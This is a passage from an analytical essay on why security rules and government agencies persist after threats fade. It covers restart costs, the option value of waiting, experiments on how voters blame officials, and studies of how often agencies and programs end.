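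The band widens if rebuilding takes time. If the rule would cut the risk by 2 points once the threat had returned, a year without it would add 20 units of expected harm and save 10 in running costs. This net loss of 10 adds to the restart cost and lowers the threshold for repeal to 0.6 points. The unprotected period starts when the threat returns, which may be well before officials notice.

| What restarting the rule involves | Repeal or suspension pays if the rule cuts annual risk by less than |
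|---|---|
| No cost | 1.0 points |
| A cost of 2 | 0.98 points |
| A cost of 5, after standby costs of 1 a year | 0.85 points |
| A cost of 30 | 0.7 points |
| A cost of 30 and one year unprotected, when the rule would have cut risk by 2 points | 0.6 points |
| A cost of 30 and two years unprotected, when the rule would have cut risk by 5 points | Never |

In the last row, each unprotected year costs a net 40 units, so the full cost of restarting is 110. If the chance of having to restart is 10 percent each year, repeal has an expected annual cost of 11 and can save at most 10. It is then right to keep the rule even if it currently prevents nothing, much as countries keep armies in peacetime.

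The band nearly disappears when a rule is cheap to restart. Officials can sometimes keep restart costs low by suspending a rule instead of repealing it, leaving the legal authority in place and the equipment in storage. In the third row, this standby arrangement costs 1 unit a year plus an expected half unit for restarting, while full repeal costs an expected 3 units. If an agency cites the cost of rebuilding as its reason for keeping a rule at full strength, it should therefore be able to explain why it cannot put the rule on standby.

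The result also depends on how likely the threat is to return. At a 2 percent annual chance, a restart cost of 30 lowers the threshold only to 0.94 points, while at 30 percent, the same cost lowers it to 0.1. Saying that a threat "could return" is therefore too vague to determine the threshold.

Economists developed this reasoning to explain the behaviour of firms. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observed that firms wait to invest until the price of their product is well above long-run average cost, and that once in business they stay for long periods while making losses. He explained both habits as a sensible response to uncertainty when entering and leaving a market is costly.

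The arithmetic above compares one repeal with one later restart. When conditions fluctuate continually, the case for leaving a rule unchanged can be stronger. *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) analyses an operator who can run a system in a high or a low mode and pays a setup cost for each switch, while conditions vary at random around an average. Between the two switching thresholds, the operator should do nothing. Waiting can be best even when an immediate, permanent switch would more than cover its setup cost. In one of the paper's five cases, only upward switches can be profitable. A government in the equivalent position would tighten its rules when the threat rose and never loosen them, so its record would look like a ratchet even though every decision was correct.

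### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The third argument comes from environmental economics, where the standard problem is whether to clear a forest. A government that preserves the forest this year can still clear it next year, but it cannot reverse the clearing. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), concluded that efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the activity to some extent. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

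The reason is that an average leaves out the chance to act on what one learns. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compared this work with the theory of business investment in Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) and showed that the two are formally equivalent. Applied to a rule, both define the value of waiting as

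E[max(keep, repeal)] − max(E[keep], E[repeal]),

where E means the expected value. The first term is what officials can expect if they choose after learning the facts. The second is what they can expect if they choose now, on averages. The difference is never negative. Fisher noted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, had used only the second term.

The same rule, for example, costs 10 a year and would cost 30 to restart. Officials think there is a one-in-four chance that it cuts the annual risk by 1.5 points and a three-in-four chance that the cut is only 0.3. The average cut is 0.6 points, so the rule prevents an expected loss of 6 units a year at a cost of 10. A study will show which estimate is right in one year, whether or not the rule is in force, and the danger will then last another ten years.

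1. If officials repeal the rule now and never restore it, they gain and lose nothing.
2. If they keep it for good, they lose an expected 4 units a year.
3. If they keep it until the study is finished, they lose an expected 4 units in that year. If the rule turns out to be strong, they then gain 5 units a year for ten years. If it is weak, they repeal it. The expected total is a quarter of 50, minus 4, or 8.5 units.
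4. If they repeal it now and rebuild it only if the study is favourable, they can expect a quarter of 50 − 30, or 5 units.

Keeping the rule for the year is the best choice, although on average the rule does more harm than good. This result depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, the three conditions that OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, lists for an option of this kind. If restarting the rule were free, officials should repeal it at once and wait for the study without it, for an expected 12.5 units. If no study were coming, they should repeal it at once and permanently.

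When a government lifts a security rule, the irreversible part is usually the harm that could follow. It can restore a search requirement within days, but it cannot undo an attack that happened in the meantime. Rules on dangerous information are closer to the forest example, because lifting them is itself irreversible. Once someone has published instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, a new ban cannot withdraw them from circulation.

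Economists have applied the same reasoning to new technologies, including AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that society should adopt a technology gradually if it can learn about the risk of misuse over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, modelled a firm that can scale a technology up but not back down, and a regulator who doesn't know how the firm learns about the dangers. Because scaling can't be reversed, restraint now preserves the option of stopping later. The regulator's best guarantee against a bad outcome is a cap on how far the firm may scale the technology by each date. The cap depends on what the regulator has learned by then, and can stay the same or rise. The model therefore supports keeping a restriction while the danger is unclear, but not one that stays fixed whatever the regulator learns.

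### Limits of the case for waiting

The same argument is a reason to hesitate before adopting a rule. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility in environmental policy. Pollution may do permanent damage, which favours acting early. But a policy also commits society to costs it cannot recover, such as the cost of scrubbers on power plants, and this favours waiting.

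In Pindyck's numerical example, a government should pay to stop emissions once the stock of a pollutant passes a critical level. Uncertainty and decay both raise that level, so the government should wait longer. If the pollutant never decays, the level rises from 5.48 to 16.21 million tons as a measure of random variation in the stock rises from 0.3 to 4. If the pollutant decays by 2 percent a year, the level is 11.08 million tons at the lower uncertainty and 25.75 million at the higher. Pindyck assumed that none of a policy's cost can be recovered, which he acknowledged may be extreme.

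Parisi, Fon and Ghei made a similar point about legislation in *The value of waiting in lawmaking* (2004). The cost of making a law can't be recovered if the law fails, its benefits are uncertain, and legislators can postpone both new laws and changes to old ones. Someone who defends an existing rule by arguing that legislators should wait for more information should accept the same argument against the next rule.

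The argument against adopting a rule is stronger if the rule is likely to persist. If legislators expect it to stay in force whatever happens, they should weigh its burdens over decades instead of a few years. The economist Charles Sims lists political inflexibility alongside unrecoverable costs as a reason for less strict environmental policy, and writes that their combined effect is often larger than that of irreversible damage. This makes Posner and Vermeule's objection that rational people would foresee a ratchet more precise. Such people would demand stronger evidence before tightening the rules, and the value of waiting cannot by itself justify both tightening quickly and loosening slowly.

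The losses from a restriction can also be irreversible. If a limit on laboratory work delays by five years a vaccine that would save 1,000 lives a year, 5,000 people die whom the vaccine would have saved, and lifting the limit later can't undo those deaths. Research teams also break up and their members move to other fields. Treating the harm from an attack as permanent but the lost research as only a delay biases an analysis toward keeping the restriction from the start.

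Keeping a rule may also prevent the learning that is supposed to justify it. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) examines proposals to delay AI until its harms are well understood. It finds that if regulators learn about harms mainly from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. This holds best for harms that are small or repairable. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for learning both with and without use, and stress that learning by use risks scaling up a dangerous technology that nobody can then withdraw. A security rule that applies everywhere, all the time, offers no comparison from which to estimate its effect. The equivalent of learning by use is to relax the rule in a few places where a mistake would be tolerable.

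Waiting is also worthwhile only for a limited time. In the example above, each year of study costs an expected 4 units, and repealing now and rebuilding if necessary is worth 5, so keeping the rule is worthwhile only if the study takes less than about 1.9 years. Without a completion date, officials cannot make this calculation, and they could use "we might learn more" to justify keeping any rule forever. They also need to state beforehand which result would lead them to repeal, since a study that cannot change the decision has no value in the formula.

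Officials who need a study should usually start it now. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when an AI developer should set aside extra time for safety research. If the research is equally productive at every stage and its results remain useful for later models, it is best done at the start. Waiting is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early results would have become less useful by then. A security agency could have similar reasons to delay studying a rule, for example if a better test will soon be available, but it should state them.

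The practical value of waiting is uncertain even in environmental economics, where the idea began. The OECD chapter reports finding few estimates. In one, for tropical forests in Costa Rica, the option to wait justified some additional conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of value, such as how much the forests benefit other countries. Another, from a survey of 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, put the value of waiting a year to learn more at over 75 percent of what respondents would pay for cleaner water. For most security rules, a rough estimate of what the rule prevents would probably improve the decision more than a precise estimate of the value of waiting.

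### Signs of a rational decision

The official in the earlier blame example kept a useless rule after the threat had fallen to 0.2 percent. To an outsider, that official looks the same as one who kept a useful rule for good reasons. But the good reasons involve quantities that a careful official would have had to consider, and considering them often leaves a record.

An agency makes a stronger case for keeping a rule when it estimates, even roughly, the rule's own effect. If it has considered what would happen without the rule, it can give a range and explain where the range came from. An agency that cites only the number of people at risk, or the damage a successful attack would do, has described the threat but not how much the rule reduces it. The lack of an estimate doesn't prove bias, since the agency may be short of data or analysts. An agency that wants to keep its budget can also exaggerate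 the rule's effect, so estimates are more convincing when they come from outside bodies or from before the dispute over repeal began.

The record should also include estimates of the restart cost, how long rebuilding would take, and how likely the threat is to return. These estimates are easier to check than the rule's effect on attacks, because outsiders can find out how long it took to train the staff the first time and whether the equipment would survive in storage. If the rule is only a line in a regulation that a minister can restore in an afternoon, hysteresis cannot explain why it is still there.

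A review that renews a rule is evidence for keeping it only if the review could have ended in repeal. BioWatch, an American program that tests city air for biological agents, continued after its evaluations, and so may any program whose evaluators lack the power to close it. To judge whether repeal was possible, it helps to know whether anyone set a standard in advance and whether the same body has ever ended a comparable rule. If ten independent reviews each had a one-in-four chance of ending in repeal, all ten would end in renewal only about 6 percent of the time. A long run of renewals therefore suggests either that the rules were clearly worth keeping or that repeal was never a real possibility.

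Partial loosening is perhaps the most telling sign, because a rule's costs and benefits are rarely spread evenly. If the rule costs 10 units a year, spread equally across 100 sites, and cuts the total risk by 0.8 points, a restart cost of 30 makes full repeal unjustified. But if 20 of the sites account for four fifths of the reduction, the rule costs 8 units a year at the other 80 and prevents a loss of only 1.6. Exempting those 80 saves 4 units a year, even after an expected 2.4 units a year for restarting the rule there. An official who weighs costs and benefits would therefore exempt them and keep the rule at the 20, unless attackers would move to the exempt sites. PreCheck was a loosening of this kind. It let some travellers keep their shoes on years before the rest, although many of them had to pay for it.

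## Experiments and surveys on who gets blamed

The blame mechanism is a claim about how people judge officials, so psychologists can test parts of it with volunteers and hypothetical attacks. Experiments show a good deal about how much people blame officials after an attack, but much less about whether loosening a rule adds to the blame.

### Blame and the likelihood of an attack

In *A policy maker's dilemma* (2011), McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther ran four studies of how people judge a government that fails to stop terrorism. In a pilot, they asked 60 undergraduates how the Department of Homeland Security should set its budget. Fifty-five percent wanted it to balance the likelihood of each attack against its consequences, and only 1 percent wanted it to concentrate on the attacks the public would blame it for most.

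Other participants did not follow that principle when they judged particular attacks. In one study, 111 Princeton students rated from 0 to 6 how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent attacks on landmarks such as the Empire State Building. The average was 3.50 if the terrorists used a hijacked aircraft and 2.90 if they used a truck bomb, although the death toll was the same. Yet the students thought the truck bomb was more likely, rating its likelihood 4.70 out of 10, compared with 3.69 for the aircraft. Students' ratings of how likely an attack was had almost no correlation with how much they blamed the government for it (0.06 to 0.09).

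In another study, 115 adults each rated twelve attacks on one of five scales. An attack's average blame rating had a correlation of 0.91 with both how severe the attack seemed and how upsetting it was. The blame rating's correlation with likelihood was −0.38, which was not statistically significant. Results were similar among 293 members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose profession is to weigh outcomes by their probability. Their budget priorities had an average correlation of 0.63 with blame and only 0.23 with likelihood.

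The last study tested whether people would take likelihood into account if someone told them about it. Half of the 180 participants saw a ranking of the attacks by likelihood, which was attributed to terrorism experts but came from 20 ordinary respondents. Those who saw it gave higher budget priority to the likelier attacks, and the strength of the correlation between likelihood and priority rose from 0.03 to 0.67. The correlation between likelihood and blame stayed at about zero. McGraw and colleagues concluded that the public will accept likelihood as a guide to spending before an attack but ignore it when assigning blame afterwards.

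That last result is weaker than it looks because each group had only about 18 people and the change in budget priorities was barely significant in a one-sided test. An observed correlation of zero across twelve attacks is compatible with a true correlation of almost 0.6 in either direction, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of likelihood on blame. The students' ratings are stronger evidence because, with a sample of 111, a true correlation above about 0.3 is unlikely.

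If the finding is right, an official who loosens a rule because experts now think an attack is unlikely will get about as much blame if one happens as an official who loosens it when experts think an attack is likely. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, both said that nobody could have foreseen them. These results suggest that such statements do little to reduce blame.

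These findings don't show that blame keeps restrictions in place. An official has a reason to keep a useless rule only if loosening it would add to the blame, and no participant in these studies read about a rule that anyone had loosened.

Public support for loosening restrictions may not protect an official either. In the experiment reported in *Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government*, Americans recalled their earlier views on Covid-19 restrictions, with an incentive to answer accurately. At the peak of the first wave, the average respondent remembered supporting significantly stricter measures at its start than they actually had. If memory works the same way after an attack, some voters who welcomed the end of a rule will believe they opposed it.

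### Acts, omissions and outcomes

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm more harshly when someone causes it by acting than by failing to act. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found it in decisions about vaccination, where people preferred not to vaccinate a child even when this was at least as dangerous as the vaccine. If voters see repealing a rule as an act and leaving it alone as an omission, the same bias would lead them to assign more blame for harm caused by repeal than for harm caused by keeping the rule.

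Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued that the evidence for a general bias was weak, because vaccination is an unusually complicated moral problem and the results depended on how researchers asked the question. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore repeated an experiment that used everyday stories, and showed each of 313 Americans only one version of each story. In one story, a tennis player hopes that his opponent will eat a salad dressing that makes the opponent ill. The player either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Across this story and one about a witness to a car accident, participants rated the harmful act as more immoral than the omission by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and assigned more responsibility for it by 0.40 to 0.53. A difference of 0.45 means that the average person judging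 the act was harsher than about two thirds of those judging the omission.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, also found an average effect of 0.45, but the confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.77 and there were some signs that weak results had gone unpublished. The effect was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for people's own decisions.

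It is uncertain how far this applies to officials. An early poster on the meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, suggested that the bias may be weaker when the decision-maker has a high degree of responsibility for the person harmed. A minister in charge of airport security has that kind of responsibility, so voters may blame the minister for inaction almost as much as for action. The tennis player also wants his opponent to fall ill, whereas an official who drops a rule wants no one to be hurt, and a terrorist does the harm. Half a standard deviation on a rating scale also cannot be converted into votes. It is compatible with ten times as much political damage after loosening, as in the earlier numerical example, or with only a tenth more.

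Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, studied a situation closer to an official's. As their title states, people who have to answer for a decision favour the status quo more strongly if a change would create victims. This protects a strict rule already in force, but it should also hold back a new rule that would hurt people. It therefore produces a ratchet only if an attack makes those people seem unimportant for a while.

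Outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, is larger and better established. Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in a 1988 experiment with 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692. Participants read about a man with heart disease who had a bypass operation that kills 8 percent of patients, and rated the decision to operate. They rated it 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher if they read that the operation had succeeded. Even among those who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations.

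After an attack, an official who loosened a rule for good reasons should therefore expect harsh judgement, but so should one who kept it, because the outcome is just as bad. Outcome bias favours keeping rules mainly because officials get no credit for a repeal when no attack follows. People can see the heart patient recover and praise the doctor, but they don't notice the absence of an attack.

James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, also note that scholars generally consider blame more powerful than credit, because of the negativity bias that Weaver described. This bias would explain why an official gains so little from removing a useless rule, but not why an attack after restrictions are loosened would be worse for the official than any other attack.

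Their own experiment tested whether politicians can avoid blame by giving a service to someone else to run. The results suggested that they can if they delegate it to public managers, but not if they contract it out. A replication with 3,600 participants, *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, did find support for contracting out, so it is unclear which arrangement protects politicians best. *The Public Costs of Claiming and Deflecting Blame in Managing Crises* (2022) found in survey experiments that leaders who accepted blame after a crisis kept more public support than leaders who deflected it, so politicians may not always need protection.

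### Votes and disaster spending

Elections provide evidence from real choices, though mostly about storms and floods. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness brought no detectable gain in votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage.

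Voters gave officials almost no reason to prevent disasters, which counts against the view that frightened voters push governments into too much caution. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness. The estimates also allow a rough test of whether voters punish governments for preparing too little. If they did, the president's party should have lost more votes from disaster damage in counties that had received less preparedness money in the previous election cycle. The amount of preparedness money made no detectable difference. But damage had no significant effect on votes in general, and in some cases the other party had been in power when the money was spent.

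In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short dispute the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent wanted government to put prevention before relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors running for re-election. Spending more on prevention, even with higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

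The two results are compatible if voters value prevention but seldom hear about it. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) points out that the earlier study inferred what voters wanted from how they voted. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what each governor had done, whereas real voters see relief on the news and may never learn that a county has rebuilt a dam. Gilens and colleagues also found that voters passed 9 of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of similar referendums on all subjects. Eleven referendums are too few to show that preparedness is unusually popular, but they suggest that people will pay for it when asked.

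Many security rules are easier for voters to see than flood defences, so they should be harder to give up if Bueno de Mesquita's model is right. Officials, at least, treated terrorism and natural disasters differently in federal spending. Preparedness spending other than firefighting grants fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. With the firefighting grants, most of which were related to terrorism, the total rose from $1.75 to $3.55.

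None of this measures the reaction to loosening. The imaginary governors either increased spending or left it alone, and no governor cut it.

### Officials as subjects

Officials can keep a rule in place because they expect voters to blame them for removing it, even if voters would forgive them. Some of officials' beliefs about voters appear to be wrong. A national survey experiment with state legislators and the public, *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators typically assume that voters care more about relief, according to a brief on the research, 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. This mistake leads to too little prevention, so although it shows that politicians can misjudge voters, it is not evidence that they exaggerate the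 blame for loosening a security rule.

Appointed officials also face blame from politicians. Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan gave elected officials data on the performance of public services. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise*, the data made the politicians more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when performance was poor. An agency head could therefore get more blame for failure than credit for success from politicians, even if the public were fair. This weakens the case for one of McGraw and colleagues' proposals, to give some Homeland Security officials fixed or lifetime appointments, as judges have. Such appointments would protect officials from dismissal but not from hostile hearings or budget cuts.

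### The missing experiment

The most direct test would compare how much people blame officials for an attack after the officials loosened a rule with how much they blame them for the same attack when the officials had kept the rule or never had one. None of the studies above did this, and there may be no published experiment that has.

Such an experiment would be cheap to run. Each participant would read one account of an attack. The accounts would describe the same weapon and the same number of deaths, and would differ only in the history of the rule.

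| Before the attack | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Officials reviewed the rule and kept it | The blame for an attack under an unchanged rule |
| Officials loosened the rule after the assessed threat fell | Blame asymmetry, if this official gets more blame than one who kept the rule |
| The rule reached its sunset date and the legislature did not renew it | Whether a lapse brings less blame than a repeal |
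| Officials rejected a proposal for the rule | Whether refusing a rule is as risky as removing one |
| Nobody had ever proposed the rule | Whether voters judge officials by what they change |

Half of the participants should learn that the rule would not have stopped the attack. If they still assign more blame to an official who loosened the rule than to one who kept it, the extra blame is hard to justify. If the rule would have stopped the attack, some extra blame is reasonable. Versions of the experiment without an attack would measure how much credit an official gets for removing a useless rule.

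The official's party should vary too. Kellogg Insight's *When Disaster Almost Strikes, Who Takes the Heat?* describes research in which people blamed a president they opposed more than one they supported for catastrophes that had never happened. The accounts should also give different reasons for loosening restrictions, such as a lower threat assessment, a new scanner or the advice of an outside panel, to show which reasons reduce blame.

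The experiment would need about 80 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the average omission bias, and about 390 per version to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Legislators and agency staff could read the same accounts and predict the public's answers. If they predicted much more blame for loosening rules than the public assigned, they would be keeping rules out of a mistaken fear of blame.

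Even a clear result would only show how people assign blame in a study, where their answers have no consequences for them. To find out whether officials who loosen rules lose their posts, researchers would have to follow careers after real attacks, which are rare. Officials can also come under pressure before any attack, as the TSA did in 2013, when it dropped a plan to allow small pocketknives on aircraft.

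## Counts of how often agencies and programs end

Researchers have counted how many government agencies ended, and most of the counts contradict political scientists' long-held belief that agencies almost never end. Anthony Downs had argued in 1967 that an agency's risk of closure falls as it ages, and Theodore Lowi had made the same claim in 1979. If agencies almost never ended, a security rule would nearly always have agency staff with a stake in defending it.

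### How to measure the life of an agency

The result depends heavily on the list of agencies the researcher starts with. If a government creates ten agencies every year, of which five last 2 years and five last 50, then after 50 years it will have 10 short-lived agencies and 250 long-lived ones on any given day. A list made that day will be 96 percent long-lived agencies, although half of all the agencies created last only two years. An appendix to the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory, helps researchers avoid this bias by naming the agencies that have ended since 1933.

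The termination rate is the share of existing agencies that end in a given year. To calculate it over a long period, researchers divide the number of endings by the number of agency-years, where an agency-year is one agency existing for one year. A survival curve shows the share of agencies still operating at each age. If an agency is 20 years old when the study ends, researchers count it as surviving to age 20 and leave it out of the calculation for later ages, because they don't know how much longer it will last.

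It is hard to decide what counts as an ending. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Neither renaming an agency nor moving all of it to another department counted. He gives several examples from 1995. Congress closed the Bureau of Mines and ended most of its work. It also closed the National Biological Service, but most of the staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. The Interstate Commerce Commission closed too, and a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining functions.

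Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) explain in *Organizational Demography* that other researchers define an ending differently. Those who study political control may count even a change of name, such as the Dutch government's renaming of its air traffic agency in 1998, because it shows politicians reshaping the agency. Those who study institutions count only complete disappearance. By that standard, the Tennessee Valley Authority has existed continuously, although it began with flood control and hydroelectric dams and went on to run nuclear power stations.

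### Why Kaufman and Lewis disagree

Herbert Kaufman made the first well-known count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He found that 148 of the 175 agencies inside American executive departments in 1923 still existed in 1973. The other 27 had ended, a termination rate of about 0.34 percent a year.

Lewis instead listed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives the share as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. His data cover 6,550 agency-years, so the termination rate was about 3.8 percent a year, roughly eleven times Kaufman's.

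Much of the gap arises because Kaufman compared lists of agencies from only two dates. An agency created in 1930 and closed in 1960 appears on neither list. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced the 63 federal organisations created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found that about 54 percent lasted no more than 12 years, so roughly 34 of them came and went between Kaufman's two dates.

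Kaufman's list also favoured durable agencies in other ways. Those that existed in 1923 had already outlasted others founded around the same time, and many carried out functions that any government needs. Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity." He also left out independent agencies, which may be easier to close than those inside a department.

Lewis describes Kaufman's result as 27 endings among 421 agencies. This makes endings look even rarer than they were, because 246 of the 421 agencies appear only on the 1973 list and so could not have been counted as ended.

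| Study | Starting list | Ended | Endings per 100 agency-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 agencies in executive departments in 1923 | 27 (15%) by 1973 | 0.34 |
| Lewis | 426 agencies created 1946–1997 | 251 (59%) by 1997 | 3.8 |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 organisations created 1933–1936 | 47 (75%) by 2007 | 2.5 |

Kuipers and colleagues compared eleven studies from several countries and found that on average 54 percent of the organisations ended during the period studied, or about 1.5 percent a year. The annual figure understates the risk of ending because it divides the share that ended by the length of the study, as if every organisation had existed from the first year. For Lewis's agencies this method gives 1.2 percent instead of 3.8, because an agency created in 1990, for example, had only seven years in which to end.

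Government agencies may not last longer than private firms. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of organisational mortality and found the highest average death rate in the American federal government, with private companies second. Glor had expected private companies to have the highest rate.

### How the risk changes with age

In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) tested the claim that agencies become steadily safer from closure as they age. They began with a model in which a politician doesn't know how good a new agency is, and the agency's failures are rare and random. Each failure lowers the politician's opinion of the agency, and each period without one raises it. Closing the agency is costly and practically irreversible, so the politician waits until the evidence is worse than the cost of closure alone would require. The same value of waiting can justify keeping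 a rule.

The model implies that the risk of closure starts near zero, because nobody has learned anything yet. It rises as people learn which agencies are bad, then falls as the surviving agencies build up good records. Some agencies never fail badly enough to close.

To test this, Carpenter and Lewis used Lewis's data but excluded agencies that were meant to be temporary. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227 (57 percent) had ended, and the median survival time was 12 years. The risk of ending rose and then fell, peaking at about five years in the raw data and between five and twelve years in models that accounted for politics and the economy. The timing of the peak is uncertain, but the evidence is fairly strong that agencies are less likely to end in their first year than in their fifth. These results contradict Downs's claim for young agencies but are more consistent with it for old ones.

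The later fall in risk could occur even if no individual agency became harder to close. Suppose half of all new agencies have a 10 percent chance of ending each year and the other half a 1 percent chance, and that these chances never change. The average risk is 5.5 percent in the first year. After 20 years, most of the higher-risk agencies have ended, and the average risk among the survivors is about 2.2 percent. An old security agency may likewise have been hard to close from the start, rather than becoming so as it gained supporters.

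The New Deal organisations also offer a rough test of the prediction that measures adopted in a crisis outlast those adopted in calm years. Their survival curve drops steeply for about 20 years and then levels off. Nineteen of the 63 lasted five years or less, and 20 lasted at least 50. Boin and colleagues report that 54 percent had ended by age 12, compared with 49 percent of Lewis's agencies, most of which were created in less desperate times. So the New Deal organisations were not unusually durable in their early years. However, the two groups did different work, and the quarter of New Deal organisations that still existed in 2007 include some of the most important, such as the Social Security Administration.

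### Politics and money

Lewis found that an agency was about 67 percent more likely to end in a given year if the president belonged to a different party from the one in office when the agency began. The risk of ending was about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress as when control was divided. Agencies created under one party's full control that later faced full control by the other were the most exposed, and were about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years. An agency created by statute was about half as likely to end in a given year as one created by executive action, which a president can undo alone.

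Party conflict explains less about why New Deal organisations ended. Democrats had created them, and a Democratic president and Congress closed 83 percent of those that ended.

Budget deficits appear to protect agencies, contrary to the common view that governments close them to save money. Carpenter and Lewis suggest that closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay, moving staff and buying off opponents, and that another body must still carry out its legal duties. The effect is less certain than they make it sound, because it shrank when they allowed for the number of new agencies created each year, and was no longer statistically significant in one of their three models.

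That check was necessary because governments sometimes close agencies in order to build bigger ones. The creation of the Drug Enforcement Administration ended four law enforcement agencies, which would count as four closures even though the government was strengthening its enforcement of drug laws. Lewis found that agencies were about two and a half times as likely to end in wartime, when presidents reorganise the government to fight. The termination rate can therefore be high while state power is growing.

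### Programs

Counts of programs are more relevant than counts of agencies to whether rules end, since a program can close while its agency continues. Kevin Corder's *Are Federal Programs Immortal?* (2004) applied the methods used for agencies to the risk that a program will end. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked the survival and spending of federal domestic programs established between 1971 and 2003. Programs were more likely to end or shrink when the parties' strength in a later Congress differed from their strength in the Congress that created the program. A program's survival thus depends partly on whether the coalition that wanted it is still in power, even if the need for it has not changed.

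This result counts against a strong version of the ratchet, because a coalition that creates a program cannot rely on it to last after the coalition loses power. But most security programs have supporters in both parties, so a change of majority threatens them less. Spending programs also compete for money every year, whereas a restriction on private conduct may cost the government almost nothing to keep.

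A program can also be recorded as ended for reasons unrelated to its value. The federal list *Deleted Programs* includes a Justice Department program for developing antiterrorism technology, which officials removed in April 2006, citing a lack of funds. The entry doesn't show whether anybody had judged the terrorist threat lower, found the research useless or moved the money elsewhere. Clerks also delete entries when they combine two programs or decide that one should never have been listed.

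### Reduced need and poor performance

The most useful study of the ratchet claim would measure the need for each agency over time and test whether agencies become more likely to close as need falls. The nearest evidence comes from the eight New Deal organisations that existed to relieve poverty and unemployment. They lasted 8.1 years on average, compared with 31.3 years for the others. Boin and colleagues found that the relief organisations were less likely than the others to close at first, but more likely to after about five years. They think the later risk was higher probably because the hardship of the early 1930s had subsided.

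If so, a government created emergency bodies and closed them once the emergency had passed. But unemployment is much easier to observe than the threat of an attack. Officials had monthly evidence that people were finding work, and nobody had to fear that closing a relief office would lead to a disaster. The Second World War also created jobs and gave the government other uses for its staff and money. The study found no detectable effect of the national unemployment rate on closures, so the evidence linking closures to reduced need comes from the type of organisation and the timing.

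Some agencies outlive their original purpose. Boin and colleagues mention the Selective Service System, which ran the military draft and lost that role when the army became all-volunteer. The agency still exists and keeps a register of men whom the government could call up in a future war. The register may be a sensible standby arrangement, or the agency may simply have found a new justification.

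Poor performance has clearly ended some agencies. Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989, after hundreds of the savings institutions it supervised had failed. But a visible disaster is different from an evaluation that finds a program ineffective. Carpenter and Lewis' model predicts that closures come soon after visible failures. They suggest testing this with data on scandals and congressional hearings, but did not do so. None of the thirteen factors that Kuipers and colleagues compared across studies directly measures performance or need.

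If politicians learn mainly from failures, they will tend to overlook an agency that guards against a danger that has faded, because it has few chances to fail in public. The agency would then survive even if politicians did not fear blame and owed nothing to its suppliers.

### Security bodies

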